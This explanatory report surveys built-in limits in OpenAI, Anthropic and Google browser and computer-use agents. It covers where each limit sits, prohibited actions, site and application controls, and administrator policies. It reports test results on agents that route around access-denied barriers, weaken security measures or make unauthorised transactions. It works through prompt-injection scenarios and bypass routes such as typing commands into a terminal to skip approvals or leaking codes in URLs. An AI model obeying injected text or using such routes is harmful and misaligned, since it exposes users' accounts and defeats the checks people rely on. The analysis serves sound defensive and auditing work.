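# Built-in restrictions in AI providers' own browser and computer-use agents

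## What these agents do and where a limit can be placed

A browser agent is an AI system that operates websites on a person's behalf by opening pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms. A computer-use agent does the same with the programs on a desktop. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all sell such agents to the public. These are first-party agents, meaning the company that sells the agent also makes its model. Other businesses build their own agents on the same models.

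All three companies restrict what their own agents can do. The agents will not open certain sites, they stop at certain steps to wait for the user, and there are a few actions they are not meant to perform even if the user insists. A built-in limit is a restriction that the provider puts into the product itself. It works alongside the usage policy, which sets the contractual rules on what a customer may do with the service. How well a built-in limit holds depends a good deal on which part of the product contains it.

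### How the agent works

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's developer guide describes a loop. A program gives the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions. In one example, the actions are to click the left mouse button at a certain point on the screen and then type the word "penguin". The program converts these into mouse and keyboard input, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which returns the next actions. The loop ends when the model returns no more actions. Only nine actions are available: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press a key, type, wait and take a screenshot.

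The model doesn't move the mouse directly. It writes a request, which ordinary software then carries out or declines. Many built-in limits apply between the request and the action. OpenAI's guide also describes a newer arrangement, which the company recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes a short script that can combine many actions with loops and conditions. Scripts make it harder to apply limits at this stage, because a check that runs once per request must judge a whole sequence of actions, part of which may depend on what the page contains when the script runs.

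The consumer products add their own mechanisms to this pattern. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that needs one permission to read the text of web pages and another to click, type and take screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. The model can therefore work from a page's text as well as from screenshots. Google's equivalent is auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. According to Jacobs, in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*, it opens dedicated tabs and controls them with simulated keyboard and mouse input, while the page interactions go to Google's servers for the Gemini models to process.

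### What each product can reach

An agent can do harm only where it can get to, and the current products differ widely in this.

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's mode for longer tasks, has a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes their own. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described this browser in November 2026 as starting without the user's open tabs, history, saved passwords or existing sign-ins. To give it access to an account, the user signs in through a form that passes the password to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The session then stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so someone who delegates errands to the browser for months may leave it signed in to many accounts.

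An agent inside the user's own browser has most of that reach from the start. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that Claude in Chrome uses the user's existing logins (Cowork is Anthropic's product for longer, multi-step work). Auto browse works across the user's open tabs, according to the July 2026 version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommended the company's extension, then still named after its coding agent, for tasks that require the user to be signed in to sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce. The agent needs no password because the browser is already logged in, and the website may well treat its clicks as the account holder's.

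The desktop apps of OpenAI and Anthropic also have built-in browsers, which are a middle case. OpenAI says the one in the ChatGPT app runs on the user's machine but does not use the user's Chrome profile, so the user has to sign in to sites there separately.

Agents that control the whole desktop have the widest reach. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, as of August 2026, lists three tools in the ChatGPT desktop app. Browser uses the built-in browser, Chrome uses the user's own, and Computer operates desktop programs such as a spreadsheet or a music player. Anthropic offers a similar feature, computer use, in beta on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. According to a November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then a browser, and uses the screen only when neither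 will work. No sandbox, or sealed-off area, separates Claude from the user's applications. Claude asks before it uses each application, but an action in one can still affect another. Clicking a link in a mail program may open Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome, and Anthropic says it can hide the Chrome window from Claude but cannot stop the link from opening.

More people gained access to these tools during 2026. In August, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reported that Chrome's auto browse feature had come to Android phones for American subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans. By December, Google had extended the feature to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, according to *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

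OpenAI has discontinued three products that appear often in the older literature. *ChatGPT agent* states that the agent is no longer available and that the website of its predecessor, Operator, has closed. The third product, Atlas, is a web browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI told users that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, and *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it no longer receives updates. The three products still matter as evidence because OpenAI published detailed test results for ChatGPT agent.

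### What the limits guard against

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product's safety report, presents those results and sorts the dangers into three groups.

One risk is that the user asks for something harmful or forbidden. OpenAI's examples were gambling, buying regulated goods, transferring money between accounts and finding personal data that people reasonably expect to stay private.

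The agent may also make a mistake, such as buying the wrong product or typing private information into a form that the user never meant to fill in. Google's help page lists smaller errors, such as putting the wrong quantity in the shopping cart or reporting that a task is finished when it is not.

The remaining danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a web page, email or file to make an agent that reads it follow the attacker instead of its user. The text may be invisible to a person. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner using their calendar and recent emails. While comparing restaurants, the agent reads a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to another website. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as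 much the same kind of text. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the model may mistake the planted instructions for legitimate requests from the user. Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks in its internal tests now succeed, but still warns that the risk is not zero.

Mistakes, injections and harmful requests call for different remedies, mainly because the user wants protection from the first two but not from limits on the third. A user will normally refuse to confirm a purchase or message that he or she never wanted. OpenAI's 2025 summary of its safeguards lists user confirmations against injections and mistakes but not against harmful requests, presumably because a person who wants the harmful thing will approve it. The summary lists watch mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user stopped watching, against all three. Its use against harmful requests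 is a little surprising, although it at least kept users from leaving the agent to work unattended on those sites.

### Where a limit can sit

A provider can put a limit in five places. These places differ in who can change the limit afterwards and in what has to go wrong before the agent gets past it.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training or instructions | The provider, by retraining the model or rewriting its standing instructions | The judgement of the model that acts |
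| A reviewing model, which approves or blocks proposed actions | The provider; sometimes the user, by choosing a mode with or without the review | The acting model and the reviewing model, on the same action |
| Program code, such as a list of sites | The provider, and often an administrator or the user through the settings | The rule: a missing entry, a bug, or a route that the rule does not cover |
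| A missing capability | The provider, by adding it; sometimes the user, by signing in or switching modes | The gap itself: some other tool has to supply the same effect |
| The contract | The provider, by changing its terms | The user's compliance |

The example of sending an email shows the differences. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a supplier's question from a webmail account, and another message in the inbox contains a hidden instruction to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger.

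A limit placed in training works only if the model reading the inbox follows it. The model should recognise that the hidden text does not come from the user, and it should ask before it sends anything. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email. But the Send button works whether or not the model has asked, and OpenAI counted a failure to ask among the mistakes it had to guard against. Anthropic says its trained restrictions on computer use "aren't absolute" and tells users not to treat them as a substitute for blocking sensitive applications.

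A reviewing model provides a second check on the email. When Claude in Chrome works in its automatic mode, a separate check compares any consequential action, including sending a message, with the user's original request and blocks the action if the two don't match. Forwarding a bank statement clearly does not match a request to answer a supplier. A subtler injection might pass, for instance by inserting a false delivery address into the reply, because the action would still look like the one the user wanted. The hidden text could also mislead both models. Google addresses this in Chrome by isolating its reviewing model from untrusted content, so that the attacker's words do not reach it directly.

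A restriction written in program code applies regardless of what the user intends, which makes it hard to circumvent by persuasion but means it can also block legitimate tasks. As of June 2026, users of OpenAI's Chrome extension could put sites the agent may not open on a blocklist. With the webmail address on the list, no wording in a message could make the agent open the inbox, but the agent also could not open it to answer the supplier. A rule in code also covers only the route it names. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, described view-only control of desktop browsers and full control of most other applications. With those settings, the agent could use desktop control to read webmail in a browser window but not to press Send, although it could have sent the same message from an ordinary mail program.

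An agent cannot be persuaded to use a capability it does not have. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's extension gained new powers on 15 October 2026, but only in one of its two modes. In Work mode it can control the user's tabs and send messages, while in Chat mode it only gathers information from them. A user who stays in Chat can have an inbox summarised without giving the extension a way to forward a bank statement. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chat lacks the tool altogether or has it behind a rule in code. Similarly, the cloud browser has no mail account to send from until the user signs in to one there.

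Leaving a capability out of one tool doesn't stop an agent that has another tool for the same job. ChatGPT agent had a terminal, a window for typed commands, which OpenAI restricted to downloading images and certain datasets. The agent could still post a message through its browser, though not through the terminal. OpenAI seems to have considered this kind of workaround when it built its later desktop tool. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Computer Use* ruled out control of terminal programs because it could bypass the product's other security policies.

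The contract does not stop an email from being sent. OpenAI's usage policies applied to users of ChatGPT agent and forbade them to bypass its safeguards, and the company planned to use automated and human review to find violators and act against them. This may deter a user who wants to send fraudulent mail but cares about keeping the account, but it does not deter the stranger who planted the hidden text, who may not be a customer. The contract does establish who is responsible for the email after it is sent. Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including "messages sent", and Google holds them responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes.

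## Removing actions from the agent altogether

A designer first decides which actions to disable, meaning the agent should not perform them even if the user asks for them and would approve them.

A provider can leave a capability out of the product, or include it and train the model to refuse to use it. The two look much the same to the user, but a trained refusal can fail when the request is reworded or disappear in the next version of the model.

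### Capabilities left out

OpenAI removed several actions from the agent in Atlas, a browser it has since discontinued. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and it had no access to the computer's file system or to other programs. The company's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* shows that the same restrictions still applied in mid-2026.

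OpenAI explained these limits only in general terms, as protection against the risks of an agent with access to logged-in sites and browsing history, but the specific reasons can be inferred. A downloaded file may contain malware. An extension keeps running after the agent has finished, often with access to every page the user opens. Code that runs inside a page can read whatever the page shows and send it elsewhere. Without these abilities, an attacker who planted instructions in a web page could only misdirect the agent's clicks and typing inside the browser. The browser was often signed in to the user's accounts, however, and OpenAI warned that hidden instructions could still lead to data being stolen from them. It offered a logged-out mode for users who wanted to remove that access as well.

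OpenAI set a narrower download limit on ChatGPT agent's terminal, which could send only GET requests, and only for the permitted downloads. Browsers use GET requests to fetch pages and pictures, while other kinds, such as POST, are meant for delivering data to a server. Blocking POST alone would not have stopped data from being stolen, because the address in a GET request can contain any text, including a password. Limiting what the terminal could fetch made this kind of theft harder. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations when it launched the agent, so that an injection could not extract private details from that memory.

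When one way of doing a task is blocked, recent models can be persistent in looking for another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models working in simulated offices had just run into a barrier they were meant to respect, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship model, tried to find another way to finish the task in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its products' other safeguards, which would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. An error message also differs somewhat from a missing tool. Even so, a designer who removes one tool should probably expect the model to try the others.

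### Refusals taught in training

ChatGPT agent could open a bank's website, type an amount and click a button, and its browser did nothing to restrict transfers between accounts. To prevent them, OpenAI relied mainly on training the model to refuse such transfers, along with gambling and the other tasks it had forbidden.

OpenAI tested these refusals before the July 2025 launch. For one of them, it reported results for the two models that had run Operator, the agent's predecessor.

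| Test, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent refused | Operator 4o refused | Operator o3 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed financial activities, such as gambling | 97.0% | no figure | no figure |
| High-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% | 92% | 98% |
| Tasks that invade someone's privacy | 98.5% | no figure | no figure |

In all ten manual tests, the agent also refused to make decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data.

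The account transfer figures are the most informative because they got worse. The newer product, ChatGPT agent, failed to refuse in 11% of cases, compared with 2% for Operator o3. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent's model as part of the same family as o3, which suggests that refusals do not carry over reliably even between closely related models. OpenAI did not say how many cases the test contained, and the smaller gap between 89% and 92% could be chance.

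An 89% refusal rate also offers less protection when the user can try again. If each attempt were independent, a user who asked three times would get a transfer about 30% of the time, compared with 6% at Operator o3's refusal rate. Actual attempts are not independent. A model that refuses once may refuse the same request every time, and a user who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than these estimates.

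OpenAI restricted the terminal with a rule on network requests, which does not weaken when a new model replaces the old one, although the new model may be better at finding a way around it. A provider that relies on training has to repeat the training and testing for every model, and an auditor has to ask which model a published figure describes.

Newer figures are hard to compare with these because the safety chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) have no refusal test for transfers or gambling. They report instead how often the models asked the user for confirmation before completing a financial transaction. They also contain another example of a trained limit that weakened. OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes to the same files. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 for avoiding overwrites,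 GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83, and Luna, the smallest new model, 0.73. OpenAI had previously added cautious instructions to keep this score high, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, to give the models more autonomy. OpenAI called Sol's score slightly lower and noted that Sol matched GPT-5.5 on a stricter measure, which also required the task to be done correctly.

For the September 2026 figures on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, designed to induce mistakes, and counted the unauthorised transactions. It ran the tasks both with and without a written policy on when the model should stop and ask.

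| Unauthorised transactions, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the written policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With the written policy, as users get it | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Most of Astra's improvement comes from its own training, while Sol depended heavily on the written policy. The written policy is fairly recent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company trained a single confirmation policy into its earlier models. It then began training models to follow a policy in their standing instructions, which OpenAI can rewrite quickly when it finds a problem.

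These results do not update the 89% figure. They concern unauthorised transactions, meaning ones the user did not want or had not approved, whereas the 2025 test measured whether the agent would refuse a transfer the user did want. A model could do very well on the first measure and still carry out every transfer its user requested.

### The prohibited actions of Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome has a longer list of disabled actions than Atlas had. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists nine that Claude may not take "regardless of permissions". Claude may not make purchases or other financial transactions, make trades or investments, give financial advice, or handle sensitive credit card or identity data. It may not create accounts, modify system files, or permanently delete anything, which includes emptying the trash and deleting emails, files or messages. To protect against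 attackers, it also may not download files from untrusted sources or carry out instructions that it finds in emails or web content.

The prohibitions differ in kind. Claude can write financial advice as it writes any other text, so that prohibition is very unlikely to reflect a missing capability. The rule about instructions in emails requires Claude to judge who is asking. Read literally, it would stop Claude from following a colleague's emailed directions for filling in an expense form, even if the user had asked it to. Anthropic presumably means instructions that the user has not told Claude to follow, but the guide does not say so.

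Anthropic also does not explain in the guide how it enforces the list. It describes these as actions that Claude "cannot take", that are "blocked regardless of mode" and from which Claude is "prohibited". These phrases could refer to a missing capability, a check in code and a trained refusal respectively, or they could all refer to the same mechanism.

Anthropic's safety page for the extension lists its layers of protection, including training, classifiers that scan incoming content, site blocklists, confirmations and automatic screening of actions. Anthropic does not connect any of these layers to the ban on purchases or account creation. The training described on the page teaches Claude to refuse malicious instructions, and the blocklists cover types of site.

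Anthropic says that nothing automatically checks Claude's actions in the extension's "Skip all approvals" mode. If that is right, and the prohibitions still apply in every mode, they cannot depend on automatic screening in this one. They might rest on the model's training, its instructions or ordinary program code, but it is unclear from the documents which.

### Where Anthropic's help pages disagree

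Both pages describe the extension in 2026, but their lists of prohibited actions overlap very little, so an auditor checking the product against its documentation would first have to decide which page to use.

| Action | Permissions guide | Safety page |
|---|---|---|
| Stock trades and investments | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Purchases | Prohibited | Absent from the prohibited list; the user is responsible for them |
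| Entering sensitive data | Allowed with explicit permission, but card and identity data prohibited | Prohibited in one list, subject to confirmation in another |
| Creating accounts, permanent deletion | Prohibited | Absent from the prohibited list |
| Getting past tests for bots (captchas) | Among the actions Claude "cannot take", but missing from the list of nine | Prohibited |
| Collecting images of faces | Not mentioned | Prohibited |

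The most serious conflict concerns sensitive data. The permissions guide can be read as consistent if, perhaps, Claude may type a home address into a form when the user agrees, but never a card number. The safety page is harder to reconcile, because it prohibits "inputting sensitive data" without exception but also offers confirmation prompts for entering sensitive information. A user who reads the prohibition might leave the agent alone with a medical form, confident that it will stop, while one who reads about the confirmations would expect it to ask first.

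Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases, yet holds users responsible for any it makes. There would be none if the prohibition always worked. The clause may be there for cases in which the prohibition fails, or Anthropic may have written it broadly to cover anything a browser can do. Anthropic also advises users of the automatic mode to stay close when the work involves money. That is sensible advice, but it would matter less if the agent could not spend money.

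Two other statements in Anthropic's permissions guide conflict. The guide says that Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information, whatever mode the user has chosen. It also says that Claude does not pause to ask in "Skip all approvals" mode. Both can be true only if Claude abandons the task when it reaches one of these actions.

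Some of the inconsistencies may exist because Anthropic revised the documents at different times, since the safety page mentions its Ultra plan and the permissions guide does not. Whatever the cause, an auditor cannot use the documents as a specification. The only way to find out whether Claude will enter a passport number in a given mode is to try it with invented data on a test site.

The auditor would need to vary and repeat the request, and do so again after a change of model, because a trained refusal may hold for one wording and fail for another. Inconsistent results would be good evidence that the limit depends on a model's judgement, though consistent results would not prove that it is in code.

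### Keeping the agent away from its own permissions

Disabling an action usually prevents one bad outcome at a time, such as losing money on an unwanted purchase. Letting an agent change its own permissions creates a broader risk, because one mistake can remove the limits on everything it does afterwards.

OpenAI excluded four actions from desktop control in Codex, its coding agent, according to its June 2026 documentation. The agent could not operate terminal programs, operate Codex itself, authenticate as an administrator, or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts.

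An agent that could use a terminal program could get around its limits. When Codex runs a command with its own command tool, the user's chosen sandbox and approval settings apply. Suppose those settings require approval before Codex deletes a folder. If Codex could open the Mac's Terminal program and type the command to delete it there, the Mac would treat the typing as the user's own and delete the folder without Codex's approval prompt ever appearing.

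An agent that could operate Codex itself would have an even shorter route, since it could click the button that approves its own request. It could also open the settings and add programs to the "Always allow" list, which lets Codex use them without asking. Administrator access would give it access to protected parts of the system. On a Mac, privacy prompts let a user allow a program to record the screen or control other programs, and desktop control needs both permissions.

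OpenAI allows something close to an exception. If the user turns on a feature called locked use, Codex can unlock a Mac whose screen has locked and continue a task. It does this through a plug-in to the Mac's own unlocking process, and program code restricts the unlocking to active tasks. OpenAI says the software covers every display while the Mac is unlocked and locks it again if anyone touches the keyboard or mouse.

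OpenAI does not say how it enforces the four exclusions. Many code editors have a built-in terminal, and the documentation does not say whether the first exclusion, which covers terminal programs, applies to them.

Anthropic made a different choice for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the command-line version, terminals and code editors "aren't blocked". The user sees a warning that approving one is equivalent to giving Claude shell access, which would let it run commands on the machine. Claude can then click in these programs but not type, which stops it from entering commands directly. It may still be able to run code in an editor that has a button for running whatever is open. The Mac's System Settings also comes with a warning, but Claude appears to get full control of it once the user approves.

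Anthropic protects the session's own controls. Screenshots leave out the terminal window where Claude Code runs, so the prompts shown there cannot feed back into the model. The Esc key stops Claude at any time, and the software intercepts the key press so that injected instructions cannot use it to dismiss a dialog. Trading platforms are view-only, one of the few cases where Anthropic documents the specific restriction on the controls that disables an action. Anthropic also forbids trades in Chrome but doesn't say how it enforces the ban.

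The rule in Claude in Chrome is looser still. Changing permission settings and granting authorisations are not on the prohibited list, but they require the user's explicit permission. Anthropic does not say whether "permission settings" means the settings of the extension, a shared document, or both. The difference matters because sharing a document with the wrong person is a leak, while widening the extension's own access would make later leaks easier.

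Training can help here too. In the office tasks described above, GPT-5.6 Sol weakened some security measure in 8.1% of runs without the written policy and 1.9% with it, while GPT-6 Astra did not do so in either condition. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures does not establish reliability elsewhere. This is especially important for permissions, because a limit the agent can switch off works only as long as the model leaves it on.

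### What the restrictions cost

Every action a provider disables is one that a legitimate user may want the agent to take. The user loses more when that action is the purpose of the task than when it is a small part of it.

OpenAI's cloud browser shows how much removing actions can limit an agent's usefulness. In July 2026, OpenAI described a browser that could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so any task that needed either one stopped. The suggested uses were mostly searches, such as finding a flight or an item in stock at a nearby shop. By November, the browser could do both, with users entering their own passwords and confirming payments, and OpenAI was suggesting that people use it to compare plans in a utility account or update their accounting records. However, a browser with no accounts or means of payment gives an attacker very little to steal, and testing cannot make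 a signed-in browser equally safe.

The bans on permanent deletion and on answering system permission prompts inconvenience users much less. A person can empty the trash or answer a privacy prompt in a few seconds, and most tasks never trigger such a prompt. A mistaken deletion may be impossible to undo. Both actions are good candidates for removal even if the agent would handle them correctly nearly every time. The bans are more inconvenient when the user is away, because a task that reaches a forbidden step has to wait until they return.

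The companies differ on whether an agent may make purchases. ChatGPT agent could buy things once the user confirmed, although OpenAI trained it to refuse account transfers. Anthropic forbids Claude in Chrome from buying anything. OpenAI's approach saves the user the final step, which is often the least work on a shopping site. A ban protects better against an injected instruction to make a purchase, but only if something other than the model that the injection has misled enforces it. Anthropic has not said whether its ban is enforced that way.

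The browser that OpenAI now builds into its desktop app can download files again, according to *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Saving files is so common in office work that a browser agent that can't do it is of limited use.

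## Choosing which websites and applications the agent may open

The actions a provider allows can do more harm on some sites and applications than on others. A wrong click is usually harmless on a recipe page, but in a brokerage account it may sell shares. A provider can block a category of sites, make the agent ask before opening one, confine it to sites relevant to the task, or let the customer's administrator decide. Most current products combine several of these approaches.

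| Product | Off limits by default | Asks before opening |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | Adult sites and known pirated-content sites | Financial sites |
| Claude's computer use, November 2026 | Investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications | Every other application |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser, November 2026 | OpenAI names no categories | Every new site, unless the user changes the setting |
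| Gemini's auto browse, July 2026 | Google names no categories | Sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |

### Blocking a category or asking first

A category block covers only the addresses on its list. Anthropic says it is unlikely to have captured every adult or pirated-content site and asks users to report the ones it missed. Until someone reports a missed site, Claude can open it like any other. Anthropic at first blocked financial sites as well, but Claude can now open them with the user's permission.

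If the agent has to ask before opening each new site, the user judges the address and nobody needs to have classified the site beforehand. OpenAI lets users of the cloud browser choose how often the agent asks. Under "Always ask", the default, the user reviews each request to open a new site. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" opens every site, and OpenAI advises against it. Users can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting, so someone who chooses "Always allow" can still keep the agent off their bank's site. Payments and bookings need their own confirmation, even on a site the agent has permission to open.

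"Auto approve" is convenient, but a page's address is weak evidence of what the page contains. For example, a large discussion forum's address looks just as safe after a stranger posts hidden instructions there.

Claude in Chrome can get permission for several sites at once. In its manual mode, as Anthropic described it in August 2026, Claude drafts a plan that names the sites it intends to use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work on those sites but must ask before using any other. This suits a task such as copying figures from one known site to another, but is less convenient for research, where useful sites tend to turn up along the way.

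When Claude asks for permission on a single site, the user can allow one action, decline, or always allow actions on that site. Even if the user always allows actions, Claude asks before certain sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. Claude also needs approval for every action on some sites, which Anthropic does not name.

Desktop agents need similar limits for programs. Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency applications, and users can add other applications to a blocklist. The software then automatically refuses Claude's requests for them, without showing the user a prompt that they might approve by mistake. Claude Code could still view trading platforms in May 2026, so whether Claude can view a brokerage program seems to depend on the product and the date.

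Permission for an application is also much broader than permission for a site. A user who approves a mail program exposes every message in it, and one who approves a browser may expose every account signed in there.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google tries to work out which sites the agent needs for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design, called Agent Origin Sets. An origin is the combination of protocol, host and port that identifies a website to a browser. Browsers keep origins apart, so a page from one site generally cannot read what another site is showing the same user. An agent can undo this separation because it can read a message in the user's webmail and type it into a form on another site.

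The design controls access in four steps:

1. The planner, which is the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses the next action, proposes to open a new origin.
2. A gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. It does not see the contents of web pages, so instructions planted in a page cannot reach it directly.
3. If the gating function approves, the origin becomes either read-only or read-writable. The agent can take in content from both kinds but can click and type only on a read-writable origin.
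4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model. This includes iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages and often contain advertisements. If the iframe's origin is not in the readable set, the model does not see it.

The gating function for new sites is a variant of the model that reviews the agent's individual actions. It also checks the move when a page sends the browser to a new origin without the agent's request. Google treats tools outside the web similarly, classifying requests to them as reading or writing.

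Chrome's program code also checks each site against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking transactions or personal medical information, and asks the user before the agent opens one of them. If the model writes a web address itself, the code allows it only if the address is known and public, because an address can carry stolen data.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a lasagne recipe and put the ingredients in a cart at an online grocer. A comment under the recipe contains hidden instructions to open the user's webmail, find a password reset code and post it as a reply. If the planner mistakes these instructions for the user's, it proposes to open the webmail site. The gating function, which has not read the comment, has to decide whether shopping for lasagne requires email. It should refuse, so that the agent never sees the code.

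The attack gets further if the user keeps the shopping list in an email. The webmail site is then relevant, so the agent can read it and may come across the reset code. The attacker still has to get the code out. If the instructions name the attacker's own website, the gating function should refuse to add it. If the instructions are to put the code into a web address, Chrome should reject the address because it is not a known, public one. The agent also cannot post the code in a reply under the recipe, as long as the recipe site is read-only.

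However, the agent has to be able to write to the grocer's site. If it can post a public review there, the origin sets don't prevent it from putting the code in the review. The sets limit which sites can receive stolen data, and other safeguards have to deal with what the agent writes on those sites.

Program code enforces the lists of what the agent may open, but those lists come partly from a model's judgement of relevance. If the gating function wrongly accepts an attacker's site, the code will let the agent use it.

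### What Google has released

Google's first release was simpler than this design and, according to Parker, tracked only the read-writable set. In the lasagne example, the recipe site would presumably have become writable as soon as the agent could open it, so the origin check would not have stopped the reply. Chrome might still have stopped it at another stage, since the agent is supposed to pause before sending messages.

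Google's later statements do not show that it has released the read-only set. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026), published in April, reports that the Chrome security team was tuning its defences based on real use of auto browse and had built more collections of attacks to test them. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published in August, repeats that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task. Neither mentions separate readable and writable sets.

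The source code of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, offers some further evidence. In a June 2026 copy of Chromium's *actor features* (2025), a file of default settings, the main switch for checks on moving between origins was on, as were the prompts for sensitive sites and a blocklist that Chrome downloads through its component updater. But the setting that makes Chrome confirm a move to a new origin was off. According to the comments in *actor_features.h* (2025), Chrome confirms a move by asking either a server or the user. A trial mode, in which Chrome asks the server but only records the answer, was also off.

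Another default appears to relax the rule that only the gating function can add an origin, since it lets requests from the agent's tools implicitly allow new origins. Chromium also has an option to hide iframes from other sites in screenshots, but only in a screenshot method that was off by default.

Under these default settings, Chrome would not check new origins for relevance at all, but the defaults are probably not enough to conclude that the check was off for users. Google can change such settings remotely through field trials, so users may not get the defaults written in the code. To find out whether the check is running, an auditor would have to test the live product, for example by planting an instruction to visit an irrelevant site and seeing whether the agent gets there.

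Checks written in code can also have bugs. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists a high-severity flaw, insufficient validation of untrusted input, in a part of Chrome called Actor. Chromium's directory for the agent's code has the same name. Google reported the flaw internally in May and announced the fix in July, but did not say whether the flaw affected the site checks. Outside researchers can earn up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

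### Rules set by an administrator

A company usually knows better than the provider which sites its employees' agents need. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* says that administrators can set default site access to Allow or Block, then add rules for particular origins or for patterns that cover several hosts. If matching rules conflict, Block applies.

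Suppose a company sets the default to Block, then adds an Allow rule covering every host under example.com and a Block rule for payroll.example.com. When an employee asks the agent to book a room on rooms.example.com, only the Allow rule matches, so the administrator's rules permit the visit. When the employee asks for last month's payslip from payroll.example.com, both rules match and the agent cannot open the site. The employee cannot override the block by approving the visit, even with a saved "Always allow".

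A Block rule can therefore make an exception to an Allow rule, but not the reverse. If the administrator had written a Block rule covering every host under example.com and an Allow rule for rooms.example.com, the agent could not have opened the room-booking site. To permit only one site, the administrator has to set the default to Block and add an Allow rule for that site, because an Allow rule overrides the default but not a Block rule.

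When rules conflict, a block overrides an allow only for the permission it covers. The permissions are site access, uploads, downloads and debugging access to the browser. If one rule allows downloads from all of example.com and another blocks them on contracts.example.com, the agent may read the contracts but not save them. Rules cannot treat pages on the same host differently, because they apply to origins, and an origin covers the whole host.

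The order of a workspace's policies can prevent some restrictions from applying. OpenAI processes the policies from top to bottom, and if a matching policy has the setting "Stops after match", it skips those below, including the baseline for the whole workspace. Suppose the baseline blocks the payroll site and the finance team has its own policy with that setting. The block then does not apply to the finance team, whose agents may well be the most likely to visit the site. Administrators can preview the policy for a particular user, which should reveal the mistake.

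OpenAI has a similar system for desktop applications. Administrators identify a Mac application by its bundle identifier, a name built into the software, and a Windows application by its application ID or its verified publisher and product details. They can't rely on a filename alone, presumably because anyone can rename a file. A company that uses both Mac and Windows needs two rules for the same program.

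Anthropic also offers allowlists, which name the only sites Claude may open, and blocklists that add to its default categories. It recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and widening it over time. The same lists apply to both the extension and the browser built into Claude's desktop app. If an organisation has enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health data, Claude in Chrome cannot open any site until an owner allows that site or changes the default. As of November 2026, Anthropic did not offer computer use on its Team and Enterprise plans, so it did not need company-wide rules about which applications Claude could use.

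Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists equivalent allow and block policies for auto browse, although the feature was not yet available to company-managed users in May 2026. By August, Berschadski was describing employees who use auto browse. Berschadski said that a company's access controls also apply to the agent, so it isn't authorised to export data that the employee isn't authorised to export.

### Microsoft's two designs

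Microsoft uses a different default for companies. Copilot, the assistant in its Edge browser, can browse for employees only on domains the company has authorised. The feature is unavailable if this allowlist is empty, according to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, which described a preview version in May 2026. Administrators can switch on a Microsoft-maintained list of common work sites and then block individual entries. Microsoft recommended starting with a short list when it announced the feature in *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025).

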